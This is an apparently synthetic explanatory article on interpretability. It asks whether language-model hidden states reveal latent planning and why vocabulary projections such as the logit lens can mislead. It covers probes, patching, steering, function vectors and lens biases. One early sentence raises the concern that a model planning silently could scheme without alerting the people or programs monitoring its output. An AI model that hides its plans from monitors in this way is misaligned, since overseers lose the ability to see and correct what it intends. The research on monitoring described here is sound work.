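# Do a language model's hidden states reveal planning, and when does projecting them onto the vocabulary mislead?

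## Hidden states, and what would count as a plan

Language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude write text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model processes everything written so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. This procedure doesn't require a plan, but the output often looks planned. For example, rhymes land at the ends of lines, and opening sentences suit the paragraphs that follow. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses "latent planning" to mean preparation that happens entirely in a model's internal activity, rather than in a written chain of thought that anyone can read.

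Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for latent planning in the vectors that a model computes before it writes each word. One popular method translates such a vector into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The list sometimes includes a word that the model writes several steps later. It may also include words with no bearing on the computation, and the list alone is not enough to tell which are which. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) raise a practical concern in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*: a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output.

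In their test case, a model receives "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". The article comes first, but the noun determines whether it must be "a" or "an". A model that writes "an" may have had something like "accountant" available before writing the article, or it may have got the article right in some other way.

### How a transformer produces a token

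These models are decoder-only transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, punctuation marks and a few special characters. Long words often become several tokens, but we can safely treat each word of the accountant sentence as one. Each token has a numbered position, with "Someone" at 1, "is" at 6, "an" at 7 and "accountant" at 8.

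The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. Every layer takes the current vector at a position and adds something to it. The running total at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state, $h_i^{\ell}$. (Much of the literature calls the succession of running totals at one position the residual stream, and a single hidden state a residual-stream activation.)

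A layer makes two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and with slightly different symbols from those of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, they are:

$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Feedforward}^{\ell}\left(m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

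The feedforward network, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part of the layer that brings in information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector from the state at position $i$, and a key and a value from the state at each position up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives. The head's weighted sum of the values then goes into the state at $i$.

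A mask sets the scores of positions to the right of $i$ to minus infinity, so they get no weight. The state at "is" therefore depends only on "Someone who handles financial records is", even when a researcher feeds the finished sentence into the model. If that state contains any information about "accountant", the model computed it from those six words.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the reason for looking at hidden states rather than elsewhere in the network. It states as a proposition that a transformer's components communicate only through the residual stream, whether across layers or across positions. A plan inside the model therefore has to pass through that stream.

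After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that training has fixed and that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "an" exceeds the logit for "a" by one, "an" is about 2.7 times as probable. The program that runs the model may pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the program adds the token to the end of the text, and the model runs again to predict the next one.

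### Two meanings of "later"

Each hidden state has a layer and a position, so "later" can mean a later layer or a later position. For the state at "is" halfway through the layers, later layers at the same position complete the prediction of the next token, "an", while later positions are where "an" and "accountant" will appear. Planning concerns later positions, though much of what people describe as a model "knowing in advance" concerns later layers.

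An early prediction of the next word is easy to mistake for a plan. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the residual stream represents the current token in the lowest layers and usually the following one in the highest. In "is an accountant", the state at "is" shifts from representing "is" to representing "an" as it passes through the layers. A researcher who finds "an" there ten layers below the top has found only the next word, which training shaped that state to predict. Finding "accountant" in the same state could be evidence of planning, because that word is two positions ahead. Once the text has reached "an", though, "accountant" is the next word, and finding it in a middle layer is again ordinary prediction. Hanna and Ameisen's definition therefore requires that, for an input of $n$ tokens, a planned token come at position $n+k$ with $k$ greater than 1.

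A middle layer can also represent a concept that never appears in the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the state is Texas and the next word should be "Austin". A representation of Texas at the last position would be a step in working out the next word, not a plan to write "Texas".

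Attention connects the two directions. At a later position, attention in layer $\ell$ uses the states that layer $\ell-1$ produced at earlier positions, so a middle-layer representation of "accountant" at "is" can pass directly to the position of "an". The state after the final layer goes only to the unembedding, so it can affect the rest of the text only through the output token. The model may also attend to "financial records" at "an" and compute "accountant" again without using the state at "is", in which case the earlier representation was real but had no effect.

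### Planning and improvisation

In everyday use, planning means working out which steps lead to a goal and in what order. Hanna and Ameisen apply this to text by treating a particular later word as the goal and the words before it as the steps. The competing explanation is improvisation, in which the model picks each word as it reaches it, based on the text so far, without a later word guiding the choice.

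*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between planning and improvising with a couplet from Lindsey and colleagues, whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A planning model would choose "rabbit" before beginning the second line, then write words that lead up to it. An improvising model would write any plausible line and choose a rhyme, such as "rabbit" or "habit", only at the last word.

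Even a model that improvises can write a line that leads up to its rhyme. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anticipation in LLMs*, gives the example of a line of verse that ends in "true". In the poems a model trains on, the next line often ends in "you", so it often contains the kinds of words that come before "you". A model that has learned this correlation will tend to write such words, and each one makes "you" more likely at the end. The model can therefore reach the rhyme without needing a representation of "you" at any point.

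A model can also choose between "a" and "an" without having planned the noun. It may favour "an" when the text is about financial records because the two often occur together in its training text. Or it may write "a", the more common article, and then choose a noun that fits, such as "bookkeeper". Either way the sentence is correct English, so its correctness doesn't show whether the model planned the noun.

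The word "planning" is best used in a modest sense here. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning. They argue that a simpler, heuristic form of planning remains plausible, comparable to the way people prepare their next few words as they speak. Their definition does not require the model to search through alternative sentences and compare them.

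### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose someone reports that a model "already has" the word "accountant" at "is". The report could mean any of four things.

At a minimum, it could mean that the later word is predictable from the hidden state. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from a hidden state. They would collect the states at "is" from many sentences of this type, pair each with the noun that followed, train the probe on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the state encodes the noun, in the sense that an outsider can recover it, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers would have to change that information in the state and find that the output changes as predicted. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a very accurate probe establishes only a correlation. The probe may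 also have learned the association itself, since it could learn to predict "accountant" from a state that contains only "financial records". Researchers try to catch this with control tasks, in which they randomise the probe's training data and see how well it still does. Even perfect prediction need not be evidence of a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a probe could probably predict many future tokens even though counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

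A somewhat stronger claim is that the later word appears in a projection of the state. A projection, or lens, is any method that turns a hidden state from inside the stack into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, called its readout. The best-known projection, the logit lens, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer's state. It isn't trained on nouns, so it cannot have learned the answer the way a probe can. But "accountant" may still rank high because of a general drift towards financial vocabulary, and the rank alone does not show that anything in the state causes the later word.

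Nainani and colleagues use a two-part test for planning, and one part is whether the later word appears in a projection. Their stated working assumption is that a component has something to do with a token if its readout ranks that token highly. They exclude cases in which the later word already occurs in the prompt, since the component may only be responding to the earlier copy. They project features rather than whole hidden states, which others project. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that tends to represent one concept. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network to rewrite each dense vector as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands.

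Testing whether a hidden state causes a behaviour requires intervening while the model runs. Activation patching does this by replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another. For example, one can run the model on "Someone who studies living organisms is", save the state at "is" from some layer, and put it in the same place in the accountant sentence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which states suffice to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows which replacements break it.

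Ablation removes an internal value by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated input. Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state during generation to push the output in one direction. Maar and colleagues, for example, build their vector by subtracting the average state for one kind of prompt from the average state for another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some authors also use "activation patching" to refer to ablation and steering. Results from all three methods hold only for the range of inputs tested, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so a result for occupations may not carry over to poems.

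These tools let us test for forward planning, in which an early internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. Hanna and Ameisen use the term this way. Maar and colleagues use it for the creation of the representation alone, and call the planning successful when the causal link holds. Altering the representation has to change the output in the predicted way, because almost any large disturbance will alter what a model writes. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeroing a component can push the network into states it never enters in normal use. Nainani and colleagues classify a case as "can't say" when their steering produces gibberish.

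If the intervention at "is" in the accountant sentence turns "an" into "a", English grammar rules out "accountant", and the noun changes because of the visible article, regardless of what happened to the hidden representation. Steering towards "auditor", which also takes "an", would avoid this problem because the unchanged article couldn't explain the new noun.

A model can plan ahead even when projecting its hidden states onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal the planned word. The direction that represents "accountant" in a middle layer may not resemble the one the unembedding maps to that word, so an intervention on a hidden state can succeed even if the state's projection never lists "accountant".

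Backward planning also requires the same early representation to shape the words in between so that the later word fits. If we steer the state at "is" from "accountant" towards "bookkeeper", the article before the noun should switch from "an" to "a". Hanna and Ameisen use "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why forward planning does not guarantee backward planning. A model may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing "is".

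Researchers define backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues count it as successful when the intervening words make the goal word more likely. Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing the feature change the next token, change at least one further token before the target, and remove the target from the output. Taken literally, their rule excludes the accountant sentence, because only one word separates "is" from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen consider that one word, an article, sufficient.

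## The logit lens: reading hidden states through the model's own output layer

The logit lens sends a hidden state from a middle layer straight to the model's output layer, skipping the layers in between. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) interprets the readout as the prediction the model would make if it were forced to decode a token at that middle layer.

### The procedure

Suppose we want to read the accountant sentence this way in the largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. That version has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. We run "Someone who handles financial records is" through the model once and save the hidden state at each of the six positions after each layer. Then we take one of them, say the state at "is" after layer 24, and treat it as though it had come from the top of the stack. We apply the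 final normalisation, multiply by the unembedding $W_U$, and get one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{final}}\left(h_i^{\ell}\right) W_U$$

We apply softmax, sort the tokens by probability, and keep the top few as the readout. Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalised state and that token's column of $W_U$, so a token tends to rank high when the state points in roughly the same direction as its column.

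Descriptions of the method differ on whether to include the normalisation. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) includes it because the unembedding was trained on normalised vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes the lens as multiplication by $W_U$ alone. The token rankings in two logit-lens papers may therefore come from somewhat different vectors.

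Repeating the calculation for every layer and position gives 288 readouts, which researchers usually draw as a grid with positions along the bottom and layers up the side. Each cell shows the top token, and its colour shows a number such as that token's probability.

### Why the output layer can read a middle layer

Nothing in training requires this to work. As *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out, training never prepares the intermediate states for the final unembedding. The method has a chance because each layer adds to a running total. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final logits in terms of the state at any earlier layer. In slightly different symbols:

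$$z_i = \mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{final}}\left(h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_i^{k}\right) W_U$$

Here $\Delta_i^{k}$ is everything that layer $k$ adds at position $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. Applied after layer 47 of 48, it leaves out one addition, so the readout will usually be close to the model's real output. Applied after layer 5, it leaves out 43, including anything that attention in those layers would have brought in from other positions.

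That explains the late layers better than the middle ones. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), observed that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer. The rotated vectors would hold the same information, but the unembedding would turn them into nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its vectors this way. First, a layer computes $x + f(x)$, so leaving the vector as it is takes almost no learning, and directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one large one.

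### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

When nostalgebraist published the logit lens, most research on the internals of transformers studied where attention put its weight. A reader later pointed out in the comments that a paper on BERT, an older kind of language model, had used nearly the same method a few months earlier. nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every other layer. The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Somewhat higher layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and layers above those gave better guesses, though some positions skipped a stage.

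The readouts converge on the model's final output, whether or not it is correct. After "an aut", for example, an early readout ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers settled on "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma, where the abstract has "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final choice had usually risen close to the top of the list, even where it wasn't yet first.

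The post also reported that the readout jumps at the first layer and from then on almost never resembles the input token. nostalgebraist had expected it to drift slowly from the current token towards the next one. Before the first layer, a projection should mostly return the input, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows this for a small GPT-2, where the top three tokens at the word "aunt" are "aunt", "niece" and "Aunt".

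Two readers questioned how sharp that jump was. The measure used in the post was KL divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another but isn't a true distance, and each layer was compared only with the final output. When nostalgebraist compared the layers with the input instead, the jump was still there but much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, which is too low to appear in a grid cell but well above most of the vocabulary.

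Another test used a prompt of two sentences. The first contained the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second stopped just before the last word of the same phrase. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word rose to the top only in the very last layers. The model copied the word from the first sentence, so information about it must have survived somewhere in the network, even though the readouts at the last position showed no sign of it for most of the layers. A word's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost information about it.

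nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method extracts only some of the information in the activations, and expected that other information would not show up as scores over tokens. One commenter proposed telling the model to end a sentence with a particular word and watching how that word influenced the rest of the sentence. nostalgebraist thought the experiment was worth trying but was not confident that the lens would reveal much about that influence.

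A 2021 notebook extended the work to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including the GPT-Neo family, and covered attention and feedforward networks separately. The plain lens recovered little from GPT-Neo, so nostalgebraist tried a variant that keeps the model's real last layer and skips only the layers between it and the hidden state being read. Belrose and colleagues found this variant only partly successful.

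### Gradual refinement, measured

Later studies put numbers on the idea that predictions settle over depth. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the logit lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model and counted how often the top token was correct:

| Readout taken after | Top token correct |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% |
| Layer 7 | 10.8% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% |

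Most of the gain comes in the last five layers. Part of the slow start is due to the lens, because a fitted projection scores higher at every layer except the last. The timing also varies a great deal between words. "Lincoln" ranked first after "Abraham" from the first layer, while in another sentence "moon" didn't rank above "planet" until the eleventh.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe how predictions form across layers as "guess-then-refine". They used the tuned lens, a fitted projection, on four open models. In one of them, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top readouts after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of those early readouts. They attribute this pattern to early states having gathered little context, which makes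 a common word the best guess.

On multiple-choice questions, the readouts suggested that the model first collects the valid answer letters and only later chooses among them. The researchers also tested this without a projection. They took a hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answer should be "positive" or "negative", and patched it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one. The switch came at about the depth the projection had indicated, so for this task the readouts tracked something that the model used.

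Some of the regularity in a logit lens grid, however, evidently comes from the architecture alone. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer version. They found that the first-ranked token tends to become fixed at some layer, the second-ranked one at a later layer, and so on. In their example, "toy" settles at layer 44, "ball" at 45 and "ribbon" at 46. When they repeated the analysis on an untrained copy of the model with random weights, the tokens still tended to settle in order, up to the fourth.

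### How researchers use the lens now

Recent papers mostly use the logit lens to find the depth at which a model's prediction changes. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) records a "settling layer" for each generated token, the earliest layer from which the top readout stays the same. *The Hard Decision Layer* follows the scores of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for the point at which the correct answer to a character-counting question starts to weaken.

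The plain logit lens remains convenient, although fitted lenses have been available for years. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, chose it for a browser tool that lets beginners inspect large open models, since a fitted lens needs separate preparation for each model and adds a step that the model never performs. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it to study Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. When they asked Llama-2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers ranked the English word "flower" first, and later layers ranked the Chinese character first. They chose the plain lens because one trained to match the final output would have tended to remove the English words they were studying. They suggest that the middle layers represent the concept in a form that happens to lie closer to English tokens, but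 they don't conclude that the model translates into English first.

Researchers have also become more careful about what they infer. *The Latin Substrate* restricts its analysis to the last ten layers because readouts from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a high score as evidence that a state lines up with a value in the model's output space, and runs separate interventions to test whether the model uses it.

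### Projecting components and features

We can multiply any vector as wide as a hidden state by $W_U$, so researchers also project the output of a single layer or attention head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method under its usual name, direct logit attribution. A hidden state is a sum of vectors, each of which contributes separately to the final logits, though the contributions add up exactly only if we hold the scaling in the final normalisation fixed.

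A component may promote words that the model never outputs. A 2023 LessWrong post, *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, projected the attention output of layer 24 in the smallest Llama-2 model and repeatedly found country-related words, even for unrelated prompts. For "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", the projection pointed to Hawaii, but the model's continuation was about eating pineapples fresh and using them in cooking.

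Projection can also label a neuron or a feature. Each has a fixed output direction $d$, the vector it adds to the hidden state when it is active. The product $d\,W_U$ shows how much that addition directly raises or lowers each token's logit, and the top few tokens serve as the label. Because $d$ is fixed, the label is the same for every prompt, unlike a hidden state's readout. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces the approach to papers by Geva and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, which found that the vectors written by feedforward networks often promote recognisable groups of words. Nainani and colleagues also use this kind of projection in their test for planning.

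Such a label describes a feature's direct effect on the output, but not which inputs activate the feature or how later layers use it. If a feature's top token is "rabbit", the label implies that the feature makes "rabbit" more likely as the next word wherever it is active. Using the same label for a plan to write "rabbit" seven words later also assumes that one direction represents "rabbit" both as the next word and as a planned later word.

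### What one column of the grid shows

The unembedding scores candidates for the next token, so applying it to a middle layer's hidden state gives a provisional guess at that same token. Every cell in a column therefore concerns the same place in the text. This is easy to forget. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, participants were confused that a model predicts a next token at every position of the input, and discussing this took up much of the session.

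The Llama-2 post gives a real column, for the final word of "The capital of Germany is". The model has 32 layers, which *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* numbers from 0 to 31:

| Layer | Readout at "is" |
|---|---|
| First | "nt", as in "isn't" |
| 11 | "Metropol" and "град", words for a city in other languages |
| 14 | Relevant words in English begin to appear |
| 19 | "Capital" and "Germany" first combine into "Berlin" |
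| 20 to 24 | "Berlin" rises from under 1% to 96% |
| 24 to 31 | "Berlin" loses some probability to "a", "the", "home", "located" and others |

"nt", "Metropol" and "Berlin" are all candidates for the single slot after "is", although together they may look like a train of thought or a draft. The model writes only one of them, "Berlin". Even when "Berlin" appears a dozen layers before the end, it is an early prediction of the next word and gives no information about later positions.

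The several tokens in one cell are likewise alternatives, so "toy", "ball" and "ribbon" in the GPT-2 XL example don't show a plan to write all three. One of the philosophy students gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers before "co" became the top prediction, presumably as the start of "copilot". A cell also displays a top token however weak its lead. In the early layers of Llama-2, that token is barely more probable than thousands of others. Wendler and colleagues measured an entropy of about 14 bits there, and a perfectly even spread over the 32,000 tokens would give about 15.

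*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) lists middle-layer readouts from a model built for spoken conversation as it listened to someone say "explain their pros and cons". The readouts included "pro" at "their", and "con" and "cons" at "and". At "pros", the listed readout was "and", although "cons" was already easy to predict two words ahead. The state at "pros" may well have encoded "cons" too, but the lens ranked tokens by how well they fitted the next position.

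A word from later in the sentence can still appear in a readout. If "accountant" ranked high at "is" in our example sentence, the lens would be scoring it as an alternative to "an" for the next position. The grid cell would look the same whether the model was storing the noun for later use, favouring financial vocabulary in general, or giving some probability to "is accountant to", a possible but less common continuation.

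## Why direct projections can give the wrong words

Projecting an earlier layer's hidden state at "is" may rank "accountant" high even if the state doesn't favour the word, because training fits the unembedding only to the last layer's states. The explanations so far all depend on the ranking being correct.

### Middle layers may use other directions

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers, and leave out normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". After some middle layer the hidden state is (0, 2), and the remaining layers rotate it by a quarter turn to (2, 0). The middle state's dot products with the three vectors are 0, 2 and −2, and softmax gives:

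$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{0} + e^{2} + e^{-2}} \approx \frac{7.39}{8.52} \approx 0.87$$

| Token | Logit lens on the middle state (0, 2) | Model's output from the final state (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| dog | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| the | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The lens returns "dog", but the model will output "cat" with the same high probability. The middle state already contained everything needed for "cat", but at this layer "cat" lies along the axis that the output layer uses for "dog". If the middle state were (2, 0), the lens would return "cat", but after the same quarter turn the model would output "the". The later layers add (2, −2) to the running total of (0, 2), and the lens leaves out that addition.

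*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in axes. In a real model, a layer can store a concept in any direction that later layers can use, provided that the last few layers rotate it to align with the unembedding. nostalgebraist's reasons for expecting directions to keep their meaning suggest that the rotation will be mild, but how mild depends on the model.

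Belrose and colleagues measured the change by comparing the covariance of hidden states at different layers, which is how pairs of coordinates vary together over many texts. In Pythia 12B, the covariances of two layers were less alike the more layers lay between them. A couple of coordinates with extremely high variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the raw comparison. With those removed, the covariance changed smoothly with depth. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it. Covariance is an indirect measure, since it also changes when layers add new information without rotating anything. They also point out a simpler problem. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model can come to rely on that vector, which the lens leaves out.

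The logit lens failed on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Someone who read these tokens as predictions would wrongly conclude that the model expected every word to repeat.

Those models are old and mostly small, but a weaker version of the problem persists in much newer ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the input nor the output. One prompt had "Mars" as its unstated step and "red" as its answer. On a depth scale of 0 to 100, the logit lens found both words in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about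 58. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in keyboard characters, its readouts were largely noise at every depth. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for drift by estimating how a middle state affects later outputs on average, found relevant words in earlier layers on all of these prompts. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in the layers where it works. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Its summary of the methodological claim is likewise that both lenses work and the Jacobian lens works better.

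GPT-2 may be an exception. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This fits with earlier results, since the logit lens has worked well on GPT-2 from the start. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 has no drift, because another correction might help where the Jacobian lens did not.

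How much drift matters also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes/no prompts and saw little effect on its results. The check used a single training seed and only some of the layers. It also scored only the two answer labels, so spuriously high scores for other tokens could not affect it. Those scores could mislead someone who reads the top ten entries of a full ranking.

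### Every vector gets a top token

Softmax and sorting always put some token first, however weak the scores are. Suppose the toy model's states have a third coordinate that records how far along the line the text is, and that all three unembedding vectors have a zero there. The state (0, 0, 5) then gives each token a probability of one third. A program that draws the grid will still print a word for this state, even though the state contains only information about position. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, early layers may store positional information this way, at right angles to the unembedding vectors.

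In a real model the overlap is rarely exactly zero, so small accidental overlaps determine how the tokens rank. A large vocabulary makes the top-ranked token look more significant than it is. If the scores of 50,000 tokens were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average.

Normalisation can add to the false confidence by discarding a vector's length. Without normalisation, the state (0.02, 0.01) gives "cat", "dog" and "the" nearly equal probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. Llama and many other models divide a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which turns this state into about (1.26, 0.63) and raises "cat" to 64%. A state ten thousand times longer in the same direction would give the same readout. This matters most when researchers project something small, such as one component's output or the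 difference between two states.

A nearly random ranking also tends to produce odd words. Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the logit lens's top readouts in early layers. They think this is most likely because there are tens of thousands of such tokens, so a rare name or a piece of a foreign word in an early layer's readout needs no special explanation.

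Even after correcting for rotation, some vectors do not decode into recognisable words. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes a model whose training pushes internal units to respond clearly to specific inputs. In the middle of the network, the raw projection of what these units write is illegible. A fitted lens makes many of them readable. Most of the units respond selectively, but only about half decode to a recognisable category of words. The rest tend to carry abstract concepts, which become readable as tokens only in the last layers.

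### Function vectors that work but do not translate

A vector can have a strong and specific effect on a model and still project to irrelevant tokens. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which push a model to perform a task such as naming a country's capital. To make one, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the end of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for 15 prompts without them. Adding the difference to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt often makes the model perform the task. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

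When Nadaf projected the function vectors onto the vocabulary, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of those tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any of the task's questions. The vector for naming capitals did not promote capitals in general, though it could have. It could not have promoted the right one for each country, because the same vector was used for all of them. The vector for giving a word's first letter came closest, mostly promoting single characters, though not the correct ones. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation that later layers carry out.

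The study also asked whether the logit lens could find the answers in the model's hidden states. For each of the 72 pairs of task and model, Nadaf checked whether steering gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and whether the lens, at its best layer, had it among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time:

| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
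| Steering does not | 3 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering the model by adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88.0% of the time, while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%. Nadaf had expected instead to find answers that the lens could decode but steering could not produce.

That gap is less striking than it looks because the lens readings come from runs without the function vector. The 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the lens reproduces the model's own output. The lens made no error there, since the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. The two scores also measure different things. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens has to rank it for the next token.

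Readings taken after steering are more informative, though the difference in scoring still applies. Steering leaves readable answers in some models and almost none in others. In base Llama, the vector for capitals worked, but the lens's score stayed at or below 7.8% at every layer. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, a vector for naming the colours of objects raised the score from 1.2% to 91.8%.

Nadaf also tested whether rotated directions could explain the failures. A fitted lens made the answer readable in only one of the 14 pairs that this test counted as undecodable. But the fitted map only rescales each coordinate and adds a constant, so it could not undo the quarter turn in the cat and dog example. A small neural network trained as a probe did better. The main comparison counted ten undecodable pairs, and the probe recovered the answers in five of them after a control for what it could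 learn from shuffled labels. These five included capitals in base Llama, where it reached 39.6%. No method recovered the answers in the other five.

### Some tokens have a head start

A lens can also favour the same tokens in every context. Suppose every middle state in the toy model contains an extra (0, 1) that the later layers remove. This raises the score for "dog" in every readout, so a state that would otherwise be (1, 0), favouring "cat", becomes (1, 1) and is read as a tie.

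Belrose and colleagues tested for this bias by averaging the probability each token receives over many positions, both in the lens's readouts and in the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match, even if it were wrong at individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. Roughly speaking, the lens gave a typical output token only 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability the model gave it, and gave other tokens too much. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used differed by only 0.0068 bits. GPT-Neo is one of the models on which the lens fails badly, so the bias is probably larger there than in most models.

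Because the lens is biased, a change in its top word from one layer to the next is not reliable evidence that the model is revising its prediction. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational forecaster's probabilities should not move in a direction that an observer can predict. If the probability of "dog" reliably starts too high and then falls, anyone who knew this could profit by betting against "dog". When "cat" replaces "dog" over ten layers, the lens's bias may therefore be shrinking, with no new evidence entering the computation.

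A useful check is how often a token appears at the same layer for unrelated prompts. It would catch the country-related words that one layer of Llama-2 promoted even in a sentence about pineapples. Fitted lenses need the check too, because Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers of Qwen3.5-4B.

### Concepts longer than one token

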